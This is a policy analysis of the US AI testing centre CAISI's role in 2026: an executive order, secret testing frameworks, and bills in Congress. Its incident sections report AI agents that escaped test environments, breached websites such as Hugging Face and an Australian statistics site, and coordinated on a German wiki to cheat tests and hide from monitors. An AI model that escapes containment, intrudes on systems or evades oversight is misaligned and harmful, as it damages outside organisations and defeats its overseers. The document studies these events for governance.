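Routine testing and preparation for incidents overlap, because after an incident an official would call the same people who test models every month. But the two compete for funding when money is short. A secure facility that might stand idle for years does little to help an institute meet a target of eight reports, and an emergency team does even less.

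CAISI also has duties that fit poorly with safety testing. NIST says they include representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. NIST's March 2026 presentation also listed supporting the spread of American AI as one of CAISI's areas of focus. The Minerals Management Service similarly had to both promote and police offshore drilling. CAISI's conflict is milder because it collects no revenue from AI and approves nothing. But a foreign government might reasonably hesitate to accept its finding that DeepSeek's models are worse than American ones, even if the tests were sound.

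### Reassurance without constraint

Voluntary testing may reassure the public without constraining developers. A developer can tell its customers that the government has tested its model, while the results stay confidential and the release goes ahead. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's agreements with both institutes, says testing is essential to building trust in AI. The Associated Press contrasts voluntary AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes the cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards.

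Developers have already fallen short of voluntary promises with few consequences. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its models could do and how outsiders had helped assess their risks. The next year, it published a short document on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the model's release. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who criticized Google, but the company faced no penalty.

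Being open can even put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed that in tests Claude Opus 4 often tried to report serious misconduct by its users to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism for this, although other companies' models later did the same in similar tests.

One defence of the institutes is that the realistic alternative in these years was no government testing at all, because Congress had passed no law requiring it. A similar argument favours the Dunlop committee. The institutes also got some flaws fixed. This defence is reasonable but limited. Companies have their own reasons to repair their defences against jailbreaks, so those repairs don't show that an institute could persuade a developer to do something expensive, such as delay a release by several months.

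In their contingency plan for compulsory testing, Egan and colleagues suggest that officials look first at the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Critics said that this stretched a law meant for national defence, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed it by 1 November.

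## The AI incidents of 2026 and what the US testing centre did

Two kinds of events pushed the Trump administration to act on AI safety in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. From July, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had intruded on other organisations' websites. CAISI had experience testing models for dangerous cyber abilities, but others disclosed both problems, and the White House assigned most of the response to other offices.

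### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Mythos alarmed the government before it had done any known harm. Anthropic announced what the model could do and let only a small group of technology companies and banks use it. *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives. By Anthropic's count, the model found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software in two months. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Mythos sped up work on AI policy that officials had already begun. It could still count as a potential focusing event under Birkland's definition, because it revealed the possibility of harm.

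The developer found this danger, and the British institute published tests of it in April. The public does not know what CAISI told officials about Mythos that month. CAISI was also between directors. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, and Chris Fall replaced him. The administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason, according to Transformer. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models.

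By early May, different parts of the government were working on different plans. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department took down the web page about the agreements before the end of the month, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

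Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead in AI. The draft had asked companies to submit models 90 days before release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had personally objected to this. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows at most 30 days.

### What the order assigned, and to whom

The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a voluntary review of models that might be useful for cyberattacks. It has three steps:

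1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models reach it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

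The 30 days in the order are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release, though news reports often described them as coming before public release. A separate clause rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, while they design the tests and the framework. But neither official is on the list of those to consult when the NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered. Commerce also has no named role in the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the Treasury leads.

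There was a good case for involving the NSA, because it has long experience of cyberattacks and access to secret intelligence about them. The choices of CISA and the Treasury are harder to explain. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's work on AI risks. The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the tests.

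The Wall Street Journal, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. This supports CAISI's claim to have been ready, but it also shows that readiness counted for little when the White House chose who would be in charge.

Critics also questioned what the review would achieve. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, compared it with the usual practice of telling a software company about a flaw before publishing it. The company can then fix the flaw, but he could not see what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a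 mistake. It suggests using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation had earlier published the plan for an enlarged CAISI, but this paper proposes testers from outside CAISI.

### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

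The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House has not published the instruction. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Two later news reports support the Journal's account. *Transformer* wrote in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It is less clear whether the instruction also covered CAISI's guidelines and papers on testing methods. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, but CAISI had not resumed publication three months after the order's main deadline.

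Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

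Secrecy has a sensible purpose, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But a report can leave out such details, as the British institute's reports do. Not publishing was a serious loss for CAISI because publication was one of its few means of influence.

### The block on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos it had just released to the public. This was far more forceful than the order allowed. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

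CAISI, in the same department, seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But *Transformer* concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, business leaders and others with access to the president. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI played a similarly marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

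This is the most direct test so far of the claim that an expert body will influence what a frightened government does. CAISI had recent results on the model in question, but officials apparently acted on a company's tip instead. The evidence has a large gap, because nobody outside the government knows what CAISI found. If its results supported the tip, officials may have taken them into account without outsiders knowing.

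The government already had a compulsory power over who could use a model, which also weakens the common view that it could do nothing without a new law. But that power belonged to a different bureau, which had no duty to consult CAISI before using it.

### OpenAI's agents on other people's websites

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. A department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Also on 20 July, OpenAI described how an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment. The next day it said its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

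More cases followed. Two groups outside the company found most of them: the Nightingale collective, made up of independent researchers, and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

| Affected | Made public | Brought to light by | What links it to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, a site for sharing software | 20 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
| Hugging Face, and customers of other AI infrastructure services | 21 July, with more victims disclosed by 31 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
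| DseWiki, a small German wiki | Early September | Nightingale | Account names, and an abrupt stop after visits linked to OpenAI |
| Further websites | 9 September | Nightingale | The researchers' attribution |
| Australian health statistics website | 23 September | Transluce | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| Data USA, a site that displays public statistics | 23 September | Transluce | The researchers' attribution |
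| A digital library at the University of New Mexico | 23 September | Transluce | Unclear whose agents were involved |

In the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model escaped a test of their cyber abilities and got onto the public internet. OpenAI later found that the models had reached more organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In a statement reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident possibly the first of its kind and praised OpenAI's cooperation. He added that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

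The German case probably began earlier. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to the wiki over three months. They used its pages to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to carry on. The moderators were therefore dealing with the problem before OpenAI's first disclosure on 20 July, but the case became widely known only in September. Two days after that article, Fortune (2026) reported that Nightingale had found more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions.

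In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that agents had broken into a website run by the national health statistics agency and downloaded unpublished statistics, but no patient data. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, explains that OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation in which agents had to answer questions about Australia. When they could not find the answers in public sources, they looked for private data. OpenAI confirmed that the activity involved several Australian government websites, but did not identify the others, and was still reviewing the incident.

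### How serious were the incidents?

The known harm was modest compared with the earlier disasters. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and the Australian statistics were not personal records. Adrian Culley of the security company SafeBreach was struck that nobody had built the agent to stop when it met a control. He found it unremarkable that the agent had got past one. His view makes the problem sound more like poor engineering than a machine rebellion, and perhaps easier to fix.

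Still, a company that cannot keep its agents inside a test may not be able to contain more capable ones. The British institute had similar trouble in its own tests between 25 and 28 July, when agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that the attempts to act against real people and organisations had failed and, as far as it knew, had caused no harm. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, so the problem affected more than one developer.

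The institute published its report by 5 August, about a week after the tests ended. It is unknown whether CAISI's own tests ever went wrong in this way.

### Who explained what had happened?

METR, an independent testing group, carried out the main outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR (2026) had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to their main message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was too much for people to read, so METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigation covered a fixed set of seven questions, and METR could give only preliminary answers.

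Other governments spoke publicly about the breach. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued advice to organisations on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure.

CAISI does not appear in these public accounts as either the discoverer or an investigator of an intrusion. It may have helped OpenAI privately under their agreement. But finding and investigating intrusions was the kind of work people had in mind when they said a government needed testers ready for an incident. Two groups of outside researchers did much of the tracing from what the agents had left behind on websites, work comparable to what FDA inspectors did in 1937 when they traced bottles of elixir through shipping records.

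They were well suited to parts of this job, since anyone could read the German wiki's pages. OpenAI's internal records were harder to get. METR saw them with the company's consent, which CAISI would also have needed. With a larger staff, CAISI might have found the affected websites sooner, but only a legal power to demand records would have let it find out what OpenAI knew and when.

### The framework that stayed secret

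The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with Nvidia and other companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft was one of them. The staff did not plan to show the framework to anyone else.

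The order made the tests classified, and the threshold for covered models is also classified, but the framework itself is not. The framework is supposed to set the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property when the government has access to a model, and to determine which trusted partners get early access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". American allies did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

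*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the White House's framework for testing AI models to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the big companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. On 10 September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the framework.

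The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the National Cyber Director's office later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

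Keeping the threshold secret is defensible, since a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it. There seems to be much less reason to keep the rules on confidentiality and intellectual property secret.

This secrecy also makes CAISI's part in the framework unclear. *Transformer* heard in July that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and Reuters wrote in October that it had a role in the testing framework, but neither described the role. CAISI may well be running some of the tests, since few other offices could, but the NSA still has the authority to decide which models are covered.

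The framework also seems not to cover the problem that emerged in July. It grew out of an order about Mythos and covers access to finished models shortly before developers share them. OpenAI's agents escaped or misbehaved during internal tests, in some cases with models the company had not released. That danger would have existed for months before a 30-day review began. Unpublished clauses may deal with internal testing, but the order did not call for them. As with the 1962 drug law, the policy available when the public became frightened had been prepared for a different problem.

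### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, after the reports about OpenAI's agents, Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Microsoft, which had testing agreements with both the American and British institutes, was not among the signatories. The accord's four commitments had no dates, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept them.

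On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Super intelligence is his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. That month Trump also put him in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI. Trump also commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers.

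On 12 October The Information reported a plan to transfer three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), adds that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross already shared control of CAISI when he helped to stop its publications in June.

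The AP's account on 8 November differed slightly. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not report a formal transfer, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. CAISI still had no permanent director, although the Commerce Department had expected in July to name one within weeks.

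Some critics feared that officials could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI attention and money. Both are possible. In June CAISI had results but no influence over the decision on Anthropic's models, and an official who works near the decision-makers is more likely to be heard. The British institute has similar connections, but it also publishes, so outsiders can see whether ministers are ignoring its findings. By the time CAISI gained its access, it could no longer speak publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it is giving unwelcome advice.

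### Outside auditors by 31 December

In early December the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed dates for their commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
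- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments fit the July incidents better than the August framework does, because internal teams and controls could prevent an agent from escaping during a company's own tests. But they remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

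The arrangement resembles the steamboat law of 1838, under which boat owners paid their inspectors, with poor results. AI auditors may do better, particularly those with a scientific reputation to protect. But a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid a demanding one, and the listed commitments do not specify what an auditor must examine or who will see the results.

Stan names Clayton, his three vice chairs and Kratsios as the officials at the meeting, and nobody from CAISI, though CAISI's staff may have advised them beforehand. CAISI could also be useful to the auditors, since it has drafted guidelines on how to run valid AI tests, but the companies' commitments do not include following them.

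## What Congress proposed after the AI incidents

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI models, although its members had written many bills. One would write CAISI into law but give it no power over developers. Others would create mandates, but their sponsors disagreed about who should do the testing, and several chose someone other than CAISI.

### The bill to codify CAISI

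On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The vote came after Anthropic announced Mythos but before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. The center would continue to test models under voluntary agreements, compare American models with foreign ones and help NIST write voluntary standards. Its director would gain no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

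CAISI's director would gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director could also publish CAISI's evaluations. Both powers would have been useful that month, when the President's order on AI did not name CAISI and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. But the White House would not have to take the director's advice, and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary would find it hard to publish against the White House's wishes.

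The bill would also protect what companies tell CAISI. Nobody could publish a company's information without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This should make companies more candid, since their lawyers worry about such uses. But the protection would also make it harder to turn voluntary testing into a mandate. The FDA could draw on its own cases when it helped write the drug bill of 1933, while a future AI regulator might have to ignore part of what CAISI had learned. The clause covers information that a company supplies, so a court might have to decide whether it also covers CAISI's own test results.

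The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, at least double CAISI's 2026 appropriation, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called his own bill's figure insufficient. He offered an amendment proposing $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired on special terms, because he did not know what the limit should be. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported a larger budget but did not want the issue to endanger the bill.

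Even the Institute for Progress's minimal version of CAISI would cost more than the committee approved. Outside estimates differ mainly because they are based on different jobs for CAISI. Nobody can say what it should cost until Congress decides whether it will advise officials, test every leading model or police the developers.

### Why nothing passed in September

Pressure for a mandate grew after the July incidents. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a House committee to take up the main AI bill in September and add rules on containing models. Early that month, outside researchers traced more intrusions to OpenAI's agents, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. On 10 September, *Bipartisan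 AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked their leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. They wrote that the "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a list of minimum demands (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. Their letter did not mention CAISI.

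The House was about to begin a six-week recess lasting until after the November elections. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before then. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

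The recess explains the timing, but Johnson could have scheduled a vote before it began. Opposition from a president of his own party was probably the bigger obstacle. Congress also had no single bill to support. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and the Hawley bill, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

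In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place, but the political conditions were not. More testing capacity would have done little to change the House calendar. A public report by CAISI on the July incidents might have made it harder to call the danger a hoax, but CAISI had stopped publishing.

The policy window may still be open. Solender points out that Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and those took ten to nineteen months. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the bills of late 2026 are in practice drafts for the next Congress.

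### From CAISI to a new office, and back

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The choice was reasonable because the Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. But the senators preferred it to CAISI even though CAISI was almost two years old by then. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress had likewise proposed a new body, an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department.

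CAISI fared better in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office includes CAISI in the title of the bill's first part. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* put CAISI's authorised budget at $100 million a year, the figure Obernolte later offered in committee.

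In July the same two sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would give the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention CAISI. A forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticized the bill for creating the position in a single line of the definitions, even though the under secretary would have to produce several sets of rules within 180 days. Obernolte may have left CAISI out because his separate bill on it was already advancing. Even so, the sponsors did not plan to rely on the staff who already tested models to carry out the mandate.

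The July bill relied on private testers, which it called independent verification organisations, and worked in stages:

1. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents.
2. A company with revenue above $50 million that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would have to follow a published safety plan and pass a yearly audit.
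3. A company with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion would have to hire a licensed verifier, who could see its unredacted records at any time.
4. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary.
5. The Secretary could then restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings.

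The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule might have forced the Commerce Department to give written reasons before it blocked Anthropic's models in June, unless its export bureau had acted on other grounds.

The thresholds have a weakness that Winter and Bullock had described. The Under Secretary could raise them by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A company that built a dangerous model cheaply, as DeepSeek might have done, could escape the audit and the verifier.

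### The three bills of December

By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

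| | Bill to codify CAISI | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, with the developer's consent | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | Nobody | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order (July version) | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary |
| Federal safety standards | Voluntary | None that bind | Approval before release | Binding standards set by the government |

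MONITOR comes closest to the kind of premarket review the FDA has carried out since 1962. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. If so, the bill's model was the White House's improvised control over releases in the summer of 2026, in which CAISI played only a marginal part.

The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI, which could not require any tests in 2026, the power to order companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors evidently thought CAISI, or an enlarged version of it, could make the necessary judgments, although measuring the "rate of growth in capabilities" is harder than checking whether a model resists a known attack.

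This bill also fits the July incidents fairly well. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs referred to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders. But OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face during a test, so earlier testing would not have been enough, and the company needed better containment while it tested.

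Hashim and colleagues give no budget for any of the three bills, and Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act mentions none for the new Under Secretary. How much public money each bill would need depends partly on who does the testing. Under FRONTIER, developers would hire the verifiers, so the government would mainly need people who could license and supervise them. Under the July version, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry, which suggests that the drafters saw the danger of developers influencing the verifiers they hired. Under SAFE, the government would need its own evaluators at every major developer.

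### Did CAISI influence the drafts?

There is no direct evidence that CAISI influenced these bills. In their statements on the bills, the sponsors do not credit CAISI with testimony that changed a clause, technical advice, or a test that the drafters borrowed.

The lawmakers instead credit outsiders. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters said that researchers, experts and civil society advocates had improved the July FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Purser said the sponsors had strengthened the bill after "substantial engagement and feedback". Beyer said he was seeking advice on the SAFE AI Act from experts and safety leaders. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that he had spent four years learning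 from experts, companies and researchers. Any of these groups could include CAISI's staff, and federal agencies often advise congressional offices privately. CAISI may therefore have helped without any public record of it.

Some of the July version's wording probably came from state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with frontier AI laws in California and New York. Unlike those laws, the draft did not require a catastrophe to arise from a single incident, and its definition of a reportable safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape control. The July version includes both. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have moved towards the state laws, although they also propose to stop states from adding new ones.

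CAISI's influence shows more clearly in where sponsors put new duties. The June draft and the SAFE AI Act would give it work, and a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have it track how well AI systems can develop their successors. That bill responds to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, so the idea came from outside the government, and CAISI was a convenient place to put the work. The sponsors of all three December bills also chose the Commerce Department. CAISI is one likely reason, but the department also controls exports and had already blocked a model.

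### What could shorten an eighteen-month wait?

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after eighteen months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months before December 2026, CAISI had just received its current name and the announcement of Mythos was ten months away. The table shows what a regulator would have to prepare and how far CAISI had got.

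| Preparation | What CAISI or NIST had in 2026 | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Terms for access without consent |
| Tests | Working methods for some cyber risks | Tests for other risks, and agreed limits |
| Evaluators | Six small teams | Hiring, security clearances, conflict-of-interest checks |
| Safety standards | Draft guidelines on running evaluations | Public comment and possible lawsuits |
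| Secure computing | Plans for a workshop | Research, then construction |
| Companies' compliance | Nothing | New procedures at each developer |

Building capacity beforehand would help most with tests and evaluators. Placing four evaluators at each of the five developers would take twenty people, more than the fifteen specially paid experts the June bill would allow. The tests may take longer to prepare. In its comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not yet exist.

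Preparing in advance would shorten the wait by less than the amount of work it removes, because some of the work runs in parallel. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing the standards takes 10 months, hiring evaluators and preparing tests takes 14 months over the same period, and companies then need 4 months to comply. The wait is 14 + 4 = 18 months. If an existing body has already done most of the hiring and testing work, so that only 6 months of it remain, the wait falls to 10 + 4 = 14 months. The preparation removes 8 months of work but shortens the wait by only 4, because writing the standards now takes longer than the remaining hiring and testing work. The saving would be larger if the drafters could not write sensible standards until the tests were working, which seems likely for the newer risks.

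The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive the power to halt a model, well before the bill's evaluators were at work inside the companies. An existing testing body would be most useful in those months, when the government's best internal source of information about which models were dangerous would probably be CAISI's voluntary tests. Without testers, the Secretary would have to rely more often on tips from rival companies, as the department apparently did in June.

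### The case for lighter rules

Trump and Johnson both argue that strict rules would slow American companies while China went ahead. In his post, Trump cited Google's plan for a large plant in Finland, which he blamed on American permits, but those permits have little to do with testing models. The general worry is more serious, because an approval system can delay useful products, as the 1962 drug law probably did, and Congress would be imposing one on an industry that changes much faster than the drug industry. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements even before the July incidents.

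Industry groups also want one national rulebook. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the June draft would have suspended state laws on developing frontier models for three years, to avoid a patchwork of requirements. Companies would gain from one audit instead of several, but this argument supports uniform rules, whether strict or light. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), technology companies had lost on the issue of a single rulebook in the Senate and in Connecticut by late November.

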